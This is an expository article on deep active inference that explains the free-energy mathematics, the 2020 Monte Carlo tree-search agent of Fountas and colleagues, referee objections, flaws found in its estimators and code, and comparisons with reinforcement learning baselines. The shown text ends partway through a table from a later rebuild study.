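# Deep active inference: the 2020 agent of Fountas, Sajid, Mediano and Friston, and whether the framework scales

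## Active inference and the first attempts to enlarge it

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that grew out of theoretical neuroscience, chiefly through the work of Karl Friston at University College London. It treats the brain as performing statistical inference with a model of what causes its sensations. The brain both revises this model and moves the body to keep one quantity, free energy, low. Researchers have used the theory to model eye movements, choice tasks and curiosity, but for years their computer implementations dealt only with small artificial problems. *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020), by Zafeirios Fountas (Emotech Labs and University College London), Noor Sajid and Friston (University College London) and Pedro Mediano (University of Cambridge), described an agent that learns from images with neural networks and plans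 by sampling possible futures.

### A world model scored by free energy

Suppose a cleaning robot has to find its charger, which is in either the left room or the right room. A sign in the corridor points to the correct room nine times out of ten. The charger's location is a *hidden state*, a fact about the world that the robot cannot observe directly. An *observation* is what the robot gets from its camera and battery light. In active inference, a *policy* is a sequence of future actions, such as driving to the sign, looking at it and turning left. The robot's *generative model* is the set of probabilities that describes how likely each hidden state is, how actions change the states, and how likely each observation is in each state. In this example, it includes even odds on the two rooms and the sign's 90% reliability.

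The robot also needs a goal. In active inference, the goal is encoded as a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over observations. The designer gives "battery charging" a high probability, and the robot acts to bring about that observation. The idea comes from biology, where an organism survives only while certain inner quantities stay within narrow limits. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a blood temperature of 37°C, which an agent expects and therefore seeks.

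The *surprise* of an observation $o$ is $-\ln P(o)$, which is large when the generative model makes the observation improbable. Computing it means summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, and in a realistic world there are far too many. The agent therefore keeps an approximate belief $Q(s)$ about the hidden state $s$ and computes the *variational free energy*:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\left[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\right]$$

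Here $P(o,s)$ is the probability that the model gives to the observation and the state together, and $\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}$ is an average over states, weighted by the agent's belief. Because $P(o,s) = P(s|o)\,P(o)$, the same quantity can take another form, which Ueltzhöffer (2018), in *Deep Active Inference*, uses to explain the bound:

$$F = -\ln P(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)\right]$$

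The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the exact answer $P(s|o)$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so free energy can never fall below surprise.

For example, the robot sees the sign point left. Under its model, this had a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693. If the robot ignores the sign and keeps its belief at 50–50, its free energy is 1.204. If it moves to 90–10 in favour of the left room, which is the exact answer, its free energy drops to 0.693, the same as the surprise.

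In the theory, perception is changing the belief in this way, and learning is adjusting the generative model's parameters so that it explains observations better. An agent can also act to bring about observations that its model makes likely. Machine-learning researchers already knew the same formula, with its sign reversed, as the "evidence lower bound". They use it to train variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. This shared mathematics made neural networks an obvious tool for building larger active inference agents.

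### Scoring plans

Variational free energy applies to observations the agent already has. To evaluate plans, which concern future observations, the agent gives each policy a score called *expected free energy* and favours policies with low scores. The score is lower if the observations expected under the policy match the prior preferences. It is also lower if the policy has high *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about hidden states or the model's parameters. For the robot, looking at the sign reduces uncertainty about the charger from 0.693 to 0.325 on average, a gain of 0.368. A sign that pointed at random would provide no information gain. Information gain lowers the score for looking at the sign even if the robot does not plan as far ahead as reaching the charger. A robot with preferences alone could find the detour to the sign useful only by planning that far ahead.

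Whether this score follows from the theory is open to dispute. One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the 2020 paper, could not see how minimising expected surprise leads to minimising expected free energy. Another objected that always returning to the same unsurprising place did not look like a good policy. Prior preferences answer part of that objection, since a robot that expects to see its battery charging will find an empty corner surprising however well it knows the corner. The derivation is harder to defend, and Millidge (2019), in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*, conceded that the choice of expected free energy is arbitrary, in the sense that other motives for exploring could replace it in the same equations.

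### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the dominant way to train agents on complex tasks. The environment sends a numerical reward, and the agent learns to collect as much of it as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In this field, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, whereas in active inference it is a fixed sequence of actions. Reward does not by itself lead an agent to explore, so designers usually add exploration separately. The simplest method is to make some actions random. More elaborate agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or gaining information.

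A designer can build reward into active inference by setting the prior preference for an observation proportional to the exponential of its reward. The logarithm of the preference then equals the reward plus a constant, and an agent without the information-gain terms maximises expected reward. Millidge made this substitution to compare active inference with reinforcement learning on equal terms. If an active inference agent beats a reinforcement learner on a reward task, the advantage must therefore come from information gain or some other feature of the agent's design, not from expressing the goal as a probability.

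Reinforcement learning agents can also be model-free or model-based, a distinction that matters for these comparisons. A *model-free* agent learns directly which actions bring reward. One example is the deep Q-network, which *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) uses as its reward-based comparison. The network takes in an image and estimates, for each action, the total reward to follow. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. A *model-based* agent learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to choose. This takes more computation per decision, but it can improve *sample efficiency*, meaning the agent needs less interaction with the environment to reach a given performance.

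### Why the early agents stayed small

Active inference is model-based in its original form, and this severely limited the standard implementations, which Millidge calls "tabular". Each part of the generative model was a table of probabilities over discrete states, which the experimenter usually wrote by hand. In a few studies, the agent learned the table that links states to observations. Such a table works for a maze with a few dozen positions but cannot work for images, because it would need an entry for every possible image, and there are 2<sup>4096</sup> possible black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels.

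Planning also scaled badly, because the agent listed every possible policy, ran its model forward under each, and added up the expected free energy along the way. With four actions there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 policies of five steps. At ten steps there are 1,048,576, and at fifteen more than a billion. If actions are continuous, like the force on a motor, there are infinitely many policies and the agent cannot list them.

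Another branch of the theory handled continuous quantities by assuming bell-shaped (Gaussian) beliefs and adjusting them in small steps after each observation. But Tschantz and colleagues saw no straightforward way to extend it to scoring future plans. An agent for larger problems needed a learned model in place of the tables, and a way to choose actions without scoring every policy.

### The first neural-network agents

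Kai Ueltzhöffer's paper was, to Millidge's knowledge, the first to replace the tables for observations and state changes with deep neural networks. He tested the agent on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a small car in a valley must reach a point up the right-hand slope. The engine is too weak for a direct climb, because it can push with a force of at most 0.03 while the steep part of the hill pushes back with 0.05. The car must first reverse up the left-hand slope to gather momentum. At each step the agent received a noisy measure of its position, a distorted version of its position, and its own current action. It had to infer its speed. Ueltzhöffer set the goal by fixing the agent's prior so that it expected to be at the target for the last ten of thirty steps.

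The networks relied on *amortised inference*, in which a network learns to output an approximate belief directly instead of solving each inference afresh. A further network mapped the believed state straight to an action. Training was difficult because free energy depends on how the world responds to actions, and the agent has no equations for the world through which to compute gradients. Ueltzhöffer therefore used evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the network's parameters and shift towards those that do better. At first the agent drove straight at the hill and got stuck. After about 250 updates it found the backward swing, and after 30,000 it reliably reached the target and stayed there. Each update used 10,000 simulated runs, so finding the swing took about 2.5 million attempts at a problem with one-dimensional motion. The agent also did not plan, since it never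 compared possible futures before acting.

Beren Millidge, then at the University of Edinburgh, removed the need for evolution strategies. In this design, published as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020, one network chooses actions and another estimates the expected free energy that will accumulate after each action. The second network learns by bootstrapping, much as a deep Q-network does. Its training target is the expected free energy of the current step plus its own estimate for the next. The agent doesn't have to list policies, but it also never runs its model forward through a plan. A third network predicts the next state, but only to compute information gain. Millidge therefore classifies the agent as "model-free" in the 2021 thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*.

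Millidge tested it on three control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of benchmarks. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns one point per step, up to 500. In Acrobot it swings up a two-jointed pendulum, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. The agent received the full state in all three tasks as a short list of numbers (four in CartPole), so it had nothing hidden to infer and Millidge left out the perception network. Over 20 runs of 15,000 episodes, its mean score on CartPole reached the maximum of 500, higher than a Q-learning agent and an actor-critic agent, a reinforcement learner with separate networks for choosing and evaluating actions. The active inference agent also outscored them on Acrobot. On Lunar Lander it did about as well as them and worse than a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts the rule for choosing actions directly from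 the rewards collected.

These results showed that the approach could perform comparably to ordinary reinforcement learning on small tasks. They did not support the distinctive part of the theory, because performance hardly changed on any of the tasks when Millidge removed the information-gain term. Performance did depend on an entropy term, which keeps the choice of actions partly random and stops the agent from settling permanently on one action. Reinforcement learning researchers had already found such a term useful. Millidge suggested several possible reasons why the information-gain term made so little difference, including that the tasks were too simple to need directed exploration, and that the state-predicting network became accurate so early that little information gain remained by the time the agent was learning to act well.

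Alexander Tschantz, Manuel Baltieri, Anil Seth and Christopher Buckley, working mainly at the University of Sussex, brought planning back. Their agent learns a network that predicts the next state and searches for a good policy without listing them all. At each step it draws 1,000 random sequences of twelve actions, scores them, keeps the best 100, and draws new sequences similar to those. After ten rounds it takes the first action. Tschantz and colleagues tested exploration and reward-seeking separately. On a mountain car with continuous actions, the agent with information gain covered more of the possible positions and speeds in 100 epochs than the same agent guided by reward alone or a version with random noise added to its actions.

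Tschantz and colleagues tested reward-seeking on an inverted pendulum and the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a 15-number state and three continuous controls. Their agent performed well on both in under 100 epochs, while DDPG, the model-free method used for comparison, trained for up to 1,500. They reported that their agent was about ten times as sample-efficient.

The tenfold gain comes from a comparison with one baseline on two tasks, with five random seeds. More importantly, the experimenters had switched off the information-gain terms for these runs because the tasks already gave a steady reward signal towards the goal. This left a planner that used a learned model to maximise predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), a related paper, notes that model-based reinforcement learning had already far exceeded model-free methods in sample efficiency.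 The gain is about what one would expect from adding a model and a planner, and would probably have appeared whatever the method was called. The exploration result is better evidence for active inference itself, but it measured how much ground the agent covered, not whether it did anything useful there. The experimenters also gave the agent the full state in both experiments and left learning from pixels to later work.

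Fountas and colleagues argued for a new agent on the grounds that earlier ones had departed from the original theory in how they planned: Millidge's agent relied on a bootstrapped approximation of expected free energy, and that of Tschantz and colleagues used a reduced version of it. All of these agents worked on low-dimensional problems, so it was unclear how they would perform on richer ones. Fountas and colleagues designed the 2020 agent to take in images and estimate every term of expected free energy with a single neural architecture. One NeurIPS referee agreed that nobody had yet treated all the terms together, and considered this key to judging whether expected free energy works in practice. The referee also complained that "scaling active inference has been done before".

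## How the 2020 agent perceives, plans and forms habits

The agent that Fountas and colleagues built compresses each image into a belief about the hidden state, predicts where different actions would lead, scores those futures by expected free energy and then acts. Four neural networks carry out these steps, with almost the same design in two simulated worlds. In dynamic dSprites, the agent moves a single shape around a flat picture in four directions and earns reward by taking it across the bottom edge at the correct place for that shape. In Animal-AI, a three-dimensional arena, it can go forward, left or right, and should approach green objects and avoid red ones.

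### From an image to a belief

A dSprites image has 64 by 64 pixels. The *encoder* reduces these 4,096 values to a mean and a variance for each of ten latent dimensions, which are the model's coordinates for the hidden state. The network learns these dimensions without being told what they should represent. The means and variances define a Gaussian belief $Q(s_t)$ about the state at time $t$. The *decoder* takes a ten-number state and outputs the probability that each pixel is lit. The *transition network* takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for each dimension of the next state. Each prediction covers five simulation steps in dSprites and three in Animal-AI. The *habitual network* takes a state and assigns a probability to each action without looking ahead.

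The encoder receives only the current image, and the transition network has no memory of earlier states. This hardly matters in dSprites, where one image shows the whole scene. In Animal-AI, however, once an object has gone out of view, the belief that the encoder forms contains no information about it.

The agent trains all four networks by minimising variational free energy, which here has three parts:

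$$F_t = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t)}\left[\ln P(o_t|s_t)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s_t)\,\|\,P(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\right] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_t)}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(a_t)\,\|\,P(a_t)\right]\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the decoder gives the actual image a low probability. The second measures the gap between the encoder's belief about the state and the transition network's prediction of it from the previous state and action. The third measures the gap between the habitual network's distribution over actions, $Q(a_t)$, and the distribution that planning produces, $P(a_t)$. Separate optimisers use these terms to train different networks.

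| Network | Input | Output | Part of the loss that trains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Image | 10 means and 10 variances | Reconstruction error and prediction gap |
| Decoder | State | A probability for each pixel | Reconstruction error |
| Transition | State and action | 10 means and 10 variances | Prediction gap |
| Habitual | State | A probability for each action | Habit gap |

The encoder's ten numbers must therefore hold enough detail for the decoder to redraw the image, and they must change in ways that the transition network can predict.

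### Scoring an imagined future

For a policy $\pi$ and a future step $\tau$, the expected free energy also has three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}G(\pi,\tau) = {}& -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o_\tau|\pi)\right] \\ & + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s_\tau|\pi) - \ln P(s_\tau|o_\tau,\pi)\right] \\ & + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(\theta|s_\tau,\pi) - \ln P(\theta|s_\tau,o_\tau,\pi)\right]\end{aligned}$$

The top line measures the match with the prior preferences. The middle line is the negative expected information gain about hidden states, and the bottom line is the same quantity for $\theta$, the weights of the decoder and transition network.

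For the preference term, reward must be represented as an observation. According to Champion and colleagues, who examined the public code, the software draws the reward into the top three rows of the dSprites image, on one side if positive and on the other if negative. The decoder learns to reproduce these rows along with the rest of the image. To score a plan, the agent compares the rows it predicts with those that would show the highest possible reward.

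The two information terms are hard to compute as written, because they refer to beliefs that the agent would hold after seeing an image it has only imagined. Fountas and colleagues rewrite them with entropies. The entropy $H$ of a distribution measures its uncertainty, in nats when the logarithm is natural:

$$\begin{aligned}G(\pi,\tau) = {}& -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o_\tau|\pi)\right] \\ & + \mathbb{E}\left[H(s_\tau|o_\tau,\pi)\right] - H(s_\tau|\pi) \\ & + \mathbb{E}\left[H(o_\tau|s_\tau,\theta,\pi)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[H(o_\tau|s_\tau,\pi)\right]\end{aligned}$$

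For the state term, the transition network gives the uncertainty before the imagined image, and the encoder gives the uncertainty after it. If the transition network predicts one latent dimension with a standard deviation of 1, and the encoder narrows this to 0.5 given the imagined image, the entropy falls by $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, which lowers the policy's score by the same amount.

The term for the weights is the mutual information between the weights and an image. Because mutual information is symmetric, the agent can calculate the term from uncertainty about pixels, without representing a belief about millions of weights. It gets varied predictions from *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers and treats each resulting network as one sample of $\theta$. Tschantz and colleagues had used an ensemble of separately trained networks for the same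 purpose.

If two dropout samples give a pixel probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being lit, their mean is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the information gain. It is positive because the samples disagree, so seeing the pixel would give evidence about which is right. If both samples had given 0.5, the pixel would be just as unpredictable, but the gain would be zero because seeing it would teach the agent nothing about its weights.

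### Problems with the information terms

A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the agent averages the entropies of several predictions, which is not the same as taking the entropy of the average prediction. Fountas and colleagues agreed that the two differ and replied that the difference is the information gain, as in the pixel example.

That is correct, but the estimator that Fountas and colleagues describe does not measure this difference. They draw new weights many times to estimate the average entropy. To estimate the entropy of the average, they keep a single draw of the weights and resample only the state, which leaves no variation in the weights to average over. In the pixel example, the single draw predicts either 0.1 or 0.9, and the entropy is 0.325 either way, so the estimated gain is 0.325 − 0.325 = 0. In general, the two quantities have the same expected value under this procedure,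 so they differ only by sampling noise. Fountas and colleagues had also tried averaging the predictions first, which would give the right answer here, but they preferred the other estimator because it was faster.

Champion and colleagues found the same problem in the public code, which generates two imagined images the same way and uses one for each entropy. They also found a reversed sign in the state term, which gives a worse score to a plan expected to reveal information about hidden states. One of the agent's designers told them that the code on GitHub in June 2022 was not the code used for the published experiments, so the reversed sign may not have affected the 2020 results. The estimator problem is harder to attribute to a difference in code, because the paper itself describes the estimator.

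Their more basic objection is that the weights $\theta$ have two incompatible roles. In the training loss they are fixed numbers that gradient descent adjusts, but in expected free energy they are random variables that the agent is uncertain about. A random variable needs a prior distribution, and the paper gives none. Another referee for Fountas and colleagues had already asked how the agent could form a posterior without one. Earlier research interprets dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, which partly justifies treating the samples as draws from a belief, but the loss has no term that compares this belief with a prior. The mismatch between the two roles led Champion and colleagues to question whether expected free energy really is the expectation of the variational free energy that the agent minimises.

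They also dispute a step in the derivation of the state term. The derivation starts with an average over weights, states and images, then drops the weights from some of the distributions. This assumes that the hidden state is independent of the weights given the policy, both before the agent sees the image ($s_\tau \perp \theta \mid \pi$) and afterwards ($s_\tau \perp \theta \mid \pi, o_\tau$). Fountas and colleagues prove neither assumption, and the first looks false for this agent, because the transition network's weights determine which state it predicts.

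The alternative derivation by Champion and colleagues needs neither assumption. The two logarithms in the state term, $\ln Q(s_\tau|\pi)$ and $\ln Q(s_\tau|o_\tau,\pi)$, do not contain $\theta$, so averaging over $\theta$ leaves them unchanged. The term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q(o_\tau|\pi)}\left[H(s_\tau|o_\tau,\pi)\right] - H(s_\tau|\pi)$$

Champion and colleagues' derivation repairs the proof, but the resulting score is mathematically equal to the 2020 formula. Drawing weights at random and then an image under those weights is the same as drawing an image from $Q(o_\tau|\pi)$. Champion and colleagues nevertheless present their result as simpler and as calling for a different implementation.

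The independence assumptions still matter for the computation. $H(s_\tau|\pi)$ is the entropy of the state prediction after averaging over all the weights, but the public code uses the entropy of the Gaussian from a single pass through the transition network. The two are equal only if different weights give the same prediction. Champion and colleagues, who thank Fountas for discussion and feedback, still say in the 2024 version of their paper that the unproved assumptions put the resulting expected free energy in doubt.

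### Searching for a plan

The agent cannot afford to score every policy, so it uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly simulates futures and spends more simulations on promising branches. The root of the tree is the mean of the encoder's belief about the current state, and each branch is an action. Every simulation begins with selection. At a state that the search has already explored, the agent rates each action by

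$$U(s,a) = -\bar{G}(s,a) + c\,\frac{Q(a|s)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $\bar{G}$ is the average expected free energy found so far after that action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $Q(a|s)$ is the probability from the habitual network, and $c$ is a constant, set to 1. This version of the formula comes from Champion and colleagues. Fountas and colleagues print $\bar{G}$ with a plus sign, which would favour the worst plans if $\bar{G}$ is a score to minimise. In Champion and colleagues' account, the search then follows the action with the highest rating, while Fountas and colleagues have it sample actions with probabilities that rise with the rating.

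The habitual network influences the search through the bonus at the end of the formula. Suppose the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their scores are equal. The search initially favours the first action. After six visits, that action's bonus has shrunk to 0.7/7 = 0.1. If the search has not yet tried the second action, its bonus is still 0.2, so the search favours it instead. A bad habit can therefore delay finding a good action, but scores count for more as visits accumulate.

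When the search reaches a state from which it has not yet tried any action, it expands the tree. The agent draws an action from the habitual network, and the transition network predicts the next state. The agent then computes the expected free energy of the new branch, and can simulate a few transitions beyond it to improve the estimate. In both worlds these simulations were three transitions deep, which is fifteen simulation steps in dSprites.

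In tree search, back-propagation passes the new score back to every earlier state on the path and adds one to each visit count. It is unrelated to the back-propagation used to train neural networks. If an action has an average score of 2.0 after four visits and the next simulation returns 1.0, the average becomes (4 × 2.0 + 1.0)/5 = 1.8.

The search stops when one action has a clear lead or when the simulations run out, at 300 in dSprites and 100 in Animal-AI by default. The test for a clear lead is

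$$\max_a P(a) - \frac{1}{|A|} > T_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $P(a)$ is the action's share of the visits from the root, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a threshold. With the three actions of Animal-AI and a threshold of 0.1, the leading action needs more than 43.3% of the visits. If 16 simulations have split 7, 5 and 4, the leader has 43.8%, and the search stops. With a split of 6, 5 and 5 it continues.

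This rule does not fit the threshold of about 0.8 at which Fountas and colleagues report the best dSprites performance. dSprites has four actions, so the left-hand side can never exceed 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The rule and the threshold are the same in the June 2020 preprint and the final paper, and Champion and colleagues repeat the rule without comment. Either the experiments used a different rule, or the agent did best when it never stopped early and always ran all 300 simulations. At lower thresholds, the rule read literally would end the search after one simulation, because a single action would have all the visits. The software presumably prevents this, perhaps by requiring a minimum number of simulations.

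### From plan to action and habit

After the search, the agent samples an action with probability proportional to its visit count, looks at the new image and plans again. According to Champion and colleagues, the public code works differently. Starting from the root, it picks the most-visited action at each level, deletes pairs that cancel out, such as a left followed by a right, and carries out the whole remaining sequence before planning again. This saves computation, but it relies on the programmer's knowledge of which actions undo each other, which the agent has not learned.

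The habitual network learns by reducing the difference between its distribution over actions and the planner's. This is amortised inference applied to action, and the network's output guides later searches. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Fountas and colleagues cite for their tree search, combined a network and a search in a similar way. In the public code, however, the tree search runs only when the agent is tested, so the habitual network never learns from it.

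One referee of the paper by Fountas and colleagues called the name "habitual network" misleading, arguing that the network never selects actions and only initialises parts of the plan. That is a fair description of the full agent, in which the planner makes the final choice. The name fits better in some runs of the experiments, where the habitual network chose the actions alone.

### The precision factor

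The habit gap has one more use. The agent divides the variances from the transition network by a *precision* factor $\omega_t$, so a higher factor means more confidence in the predicted state. It computes the factor from $D_{t-1}$, the habit gap at the previous step, and four constants:

$$\omega_t = \frac{a}{1+e^{-(b-D_{t-1})/c}} + d$$

In Animal-AI the constants were $a=2$, $b=0.5$, $c=0.1$ and $d=5$. The factor is 6.99 when habit and plan agree exactly ($D_{t-1}=0$), 6 at a gap of 0.5 and 5.01 at a gap of 1. The June 2020 preprint by Fountas and colleagues gives the formula with the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make precision rise with disagreement, although its text describes a fall. The final paper and Champion and colleagues both give the decreasing form. Champion and colleagues list the formula in the public code as a departure from the paper, but the two are algebraically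 identical.

For dSprites the constants were $a=1$, $b=25$, $c=5$ and $d=1.5$, which make the factor much less responsive. If the habitual network puts all its probability on an action to which the planner gives 0.7%, the gap is about 5 nats, and the factor drops only from 2.493 to 2.482. The factor changes appreciably only when the planner gives an action favoured by the habitual network a probability much closer to zero.

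Fountas and colleagues justify the factor by arguing that a large habit gap is a sign of inexperience, so the agent should trust its predictions less and put less effort into matching the encoder's beliefs to them. As habits form, precision rises, and so does the penalty for a mismatch between belief and prediction. They compare this with the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that weights a similar penalty more heavily to encourage *disentanglement*, in which each latent dimension tracks a separate feature such as position or size.

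Fountas and colleagues call the mechanism "top-down attention". One referee thought the term was a stretch, because attention usually means focusing on one part of an input, while the precision factor changes the importance of whole time steps. Another questioned the reasoning and expected an agent with weak predictions to put more effort into learning to read its observations. Champion and colleagues point out that the precision formula is part of the model's specification and does not come from variational inference, so the theory does not settle the matter.

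## What the 2020 experiments showed and what a later rebuild found

Fountas and colleagues ran the agent in both worlds, but most of their controlled comparisons come from the simpler one, dynamic dSprites. They built dynamic dSprites from a public collection of images of squares, ellipses and hearts. The collection records the true shape, size, rotation and position of every object, so they could check the agent's latent dimensions against these values. The reward for taking a shape across the bottom edge ranges from −1 to 1.

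The agent learned from its own behaviour for 700 learning iterations, each of which Fountas and colleagues define as 1,000 optimisation steps on new data. With the supplement's batch size of 50, the agent saw about 35 million transitions. The main text gives a batch size of 100, which would double that. Either figure is far more experience than the 700 trials that one referee considered high when calling few-shot learning a hallmark of biological intelligence.

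In Animal-AI, Fountas and colleagues trained the reported agent on data generated by a simple rule, moving towards the greenest pixels, because they lacked the computing power to train it on its own behaviour. Green objects bring reward in this task, so the data already contained successful behaviour that the agent did not have to discover. The rule may also have shaped the habitual network directly. According to the main text, this network learns to reproduce the last executed action, which here would have come from the rule. In the supplement's algorithm, it learns from the planner's probabilities instead.

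In both tasks, the experimenters encoded reward in the prior preference by giving rewarding observations, such as the colour green in Animal-AI, a higher log-probability. Encoding reward this way also means deciding how much weight to give the preference relative to information gain. Champion and colleagues found that the public code averages the log-probability over the rows of the image that show the reward and multiplies the result by ten.

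### What the information terms changed

Fountas and colleagues trained four versions of the agent on dSprites. The first, a reward-only version, kept just the preference term of expected free energy. The second added information gain about hidden states, and the third, the full agent, also added information gain about the network weights. The fourth was the second version with a weaker reward signal.

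All four versions collected similar amounts of reward, although the information terms led the agent to visit more positions per round. This is not surprising, because one image shows the whole scene and moving around reveals little more. Comparing the second and third versions gives only weak evidence about the weights term, because the paper's estimator gives that term an expected value of zero.

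The three versions with information terms predicted reward more accurately than the reward-only version. They were no better at predicting the rest of the image, either immediately or five transitions ahead. Fountas and colleagues suggest that disentanglement explains the advantage. They measured it by *total correlation*, which compares the joint distribution of the ten latent dimensions with what it would be if the dimensions were independent:

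$$\mathrm{TC} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(s)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{i=1}^{10}Q(s_i)\right]$$

Total correlation is zero when the dimensions are independent of each other, and it rises when, for example, two dimensions both change with the object's horizontal position. The active inference agents with a varying precision factor had lower total correlation than the reward-only version, an ordinary variational autoencoder trained on the same images, and an agent whose precision factor was fixed at its average value. The ranking was the same as for reward prediction.

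A matching ranking across a handful of agents does not establish causation. Total correlation measures only whether dimensions are independent, and ten independent dimensions could each mix position with size. The supplement to the June 2020 preprint by Fountas and colleagues has more direct evidence. When they changed one latent dimension at a time and decoded the result, one dimension altered the object's shape and another altered the reward rows.

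The comparison with the fixed-precision agent is harder to interpret. With the published dSprites constants, the precision factor barely changes, so the two agents may have been nearly identical. If so, something else must explain the difference in their results.

### Planning and navigating without sight

Fountas and colleagues describe the dSprites agent as shifting from curiosity to goal-seeking during training, and illustrate the change with example trajectories. At first the agent had no concept of reward, considered several options and took the quickest path to the next round. After 700 iterations it planned where to take each object for the highest reward.

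In Animal-AI, the trained agent planned routes around red objects and towards green ones. It did best with a decision threshold of about 0.1 and 16 simulations per decision, fewer than the default limit of 100. Longer searches evidently did not help, perhaps because an imperfect model makes distant predictions unreliable.

A "lights-off" test removed the camera image at each time step with a set probability. The agent could still navigate for a while, even though its transition network has no memory of earlier states. Presumably it predicted each state from the one it had just predicted. Performance fell the longer the image was missing, as one would expect when errors build up, and lower decision thresholds delayed the decline. This is good evidence that the transition network had learned something usable about movement in three dimensions, but not evidence for expected free energy, since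 a reward-maximising planner with the same network could do the same.

### Computing cost

Training one version on dSprites took about 26 hours on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card. Producing the performance curves took another 10 hours for each agent that looked one step ahead or acted from habit, and about 4 days for each that used the full tree search. In Animal-AI, training on the prepared data took about 9 hours on a cheaper card, compared with 8 days for an agent that gathered its own data. Producing the planning results took about 4 more days.

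The dSprites figures are hard to reconcile with a full search at every training step. Thirty-five million decisions in 26 hours is about 370 per second. At 300 simulations per decision, the agent would have had to simulate more than 100,000 futures per second. The public code runs the search only at test time, which would explain the short training time.

### The dispute over baselines

The June 2020 preprint did not compare the agent with standard reinforcement learning, and the referees disagreed about how much that mattered. One pointed out that readers could not tell whether the algorithm took a million times longer than the most basic reinforcement learner. Another asked what a good score was, since a reward of 15 per round means little if an ordinary agent can get 100. A third asked for results on published benchmarks that other people had run. The fourth considered the lack of evaluation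 against the best reinforcement learning agents only a slight drawback, and thought the field did not deserve to be quashed by "benchmark-chasing tendencies". That referee suggested comparing the two approaches experimentally in future work and developing one of the tasks into a "killer app" for active inference.

In both the preprint and the final paper, Fountas and colleagues describe active inference as primarily a model of biological cognition, not an optimal method for collecting reward. They say they deliberately did not focus on beating the best reinforcement learning agents. They also concede that if the goal is to maximise reward, it is unclear whether the full expected free energy has significant benefits over the preference term alone. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but the experiments include no data from people or animals, so they do not test the agent as a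 model of cognition. Testing the paper's more specific claim, that the agent learns efficiently while matching reward-based agents, still requires a comparison with such agents.

According to the meta-review of Fountas and colleagues' paper, the referees accepted tree search with only the preference term as "a reasonable proxy for existing RL methods". This reward-only version shares its networks, training and planner with the full agent, so any difference between their results must come from the information terms. The comparison cannot show whether the shared design is good, because networks that learn slowly or a planner that wastes computation would hurt both versions equally. The agents in the published reward comparison also looked only one step ahead, so the baseline was not the tree search that the referees had in mind.

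The meta-reviewer rated the paper just above the acceptance threshold and noted that comparisons with three reinforcement learning methods were planned for the final version. The final version included these comparisons only for Animal-AI. Fountas and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), the actor-critic method A2C, and PPO2, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They took all three from OpenAI's public Baselines collection and used the default settings. The active inference agent did considerably better than DQN and A2C. It did about as well as PPO2 and varied less between training runs.

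Fountas and colleagues caution that this illustrates the agent's applicability and is not a thorough benchmark. There are several reasons to take the caution seriously:

- All three rivals are model-free, so the result could reflect the general advantage of a learned model and a planner.
- The paper describes the Animal-AI agent as trained on data from the green-pixel rule. If that includes the agent in this comparison, it started with examples of success that its rivals had to find for themselves.
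- The amount of training is unclear. Every agent had "2M learning iterations", but at 1,000 optimisation steps per iteration that would be two billion steps, so the term probably has a different meaning here.
- The supplement has running times only for the active inference agents, which leaves the referee's question about speed unanswered.

### Rebuilding the agent piece by piece

Champion and colleagues built a deep active inference agent in stages, on their own version of dSprites, to find out which parts let it solve a task. The agent must move squares to the bottom-left corner, and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. The reward is zero at the centre of the bottom edge and rises towards the correct corner. Each chosen action moves the shape eight times. If the shape hasn't crossed the bottom edge after 50 actions, the round ends with a reward of −1.

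The first stage was a variational autoencoder, and the second added a transition network. Both learned to reproduce the images, and the second also predicted sequences of images well. Both acted at random, and each accumulated a total reward of about −7,000 over 500,000 training iterations. A deep Q-network reached about 50,000.

The third stage added a *critic*, a network that estimates the expected free energy that will follow each action. Like Millidge's agent, it learns by bootstrapping and does not search through possible futures. Champion and colleagues trained it with five definitions of expected free energy, which the agent tries to minimize. In the table, $P$ is the transition network's prediction of the next state, $Q$ is the encoder's belief after seeing the next image, $r$ is the reward and $\psi$ sets its weight.

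| Score | What lowers it, apart from reward | Solved the task? |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P\,\Vert\,Q]-\psi r$ | A belief close to the prediction | No |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[Q\,\Vert\,P]-\psi r$ | A belief close to the prediction | No |
| $H[Q]-H[P]-\psi r$ | An image that reduces uncertainty | No |
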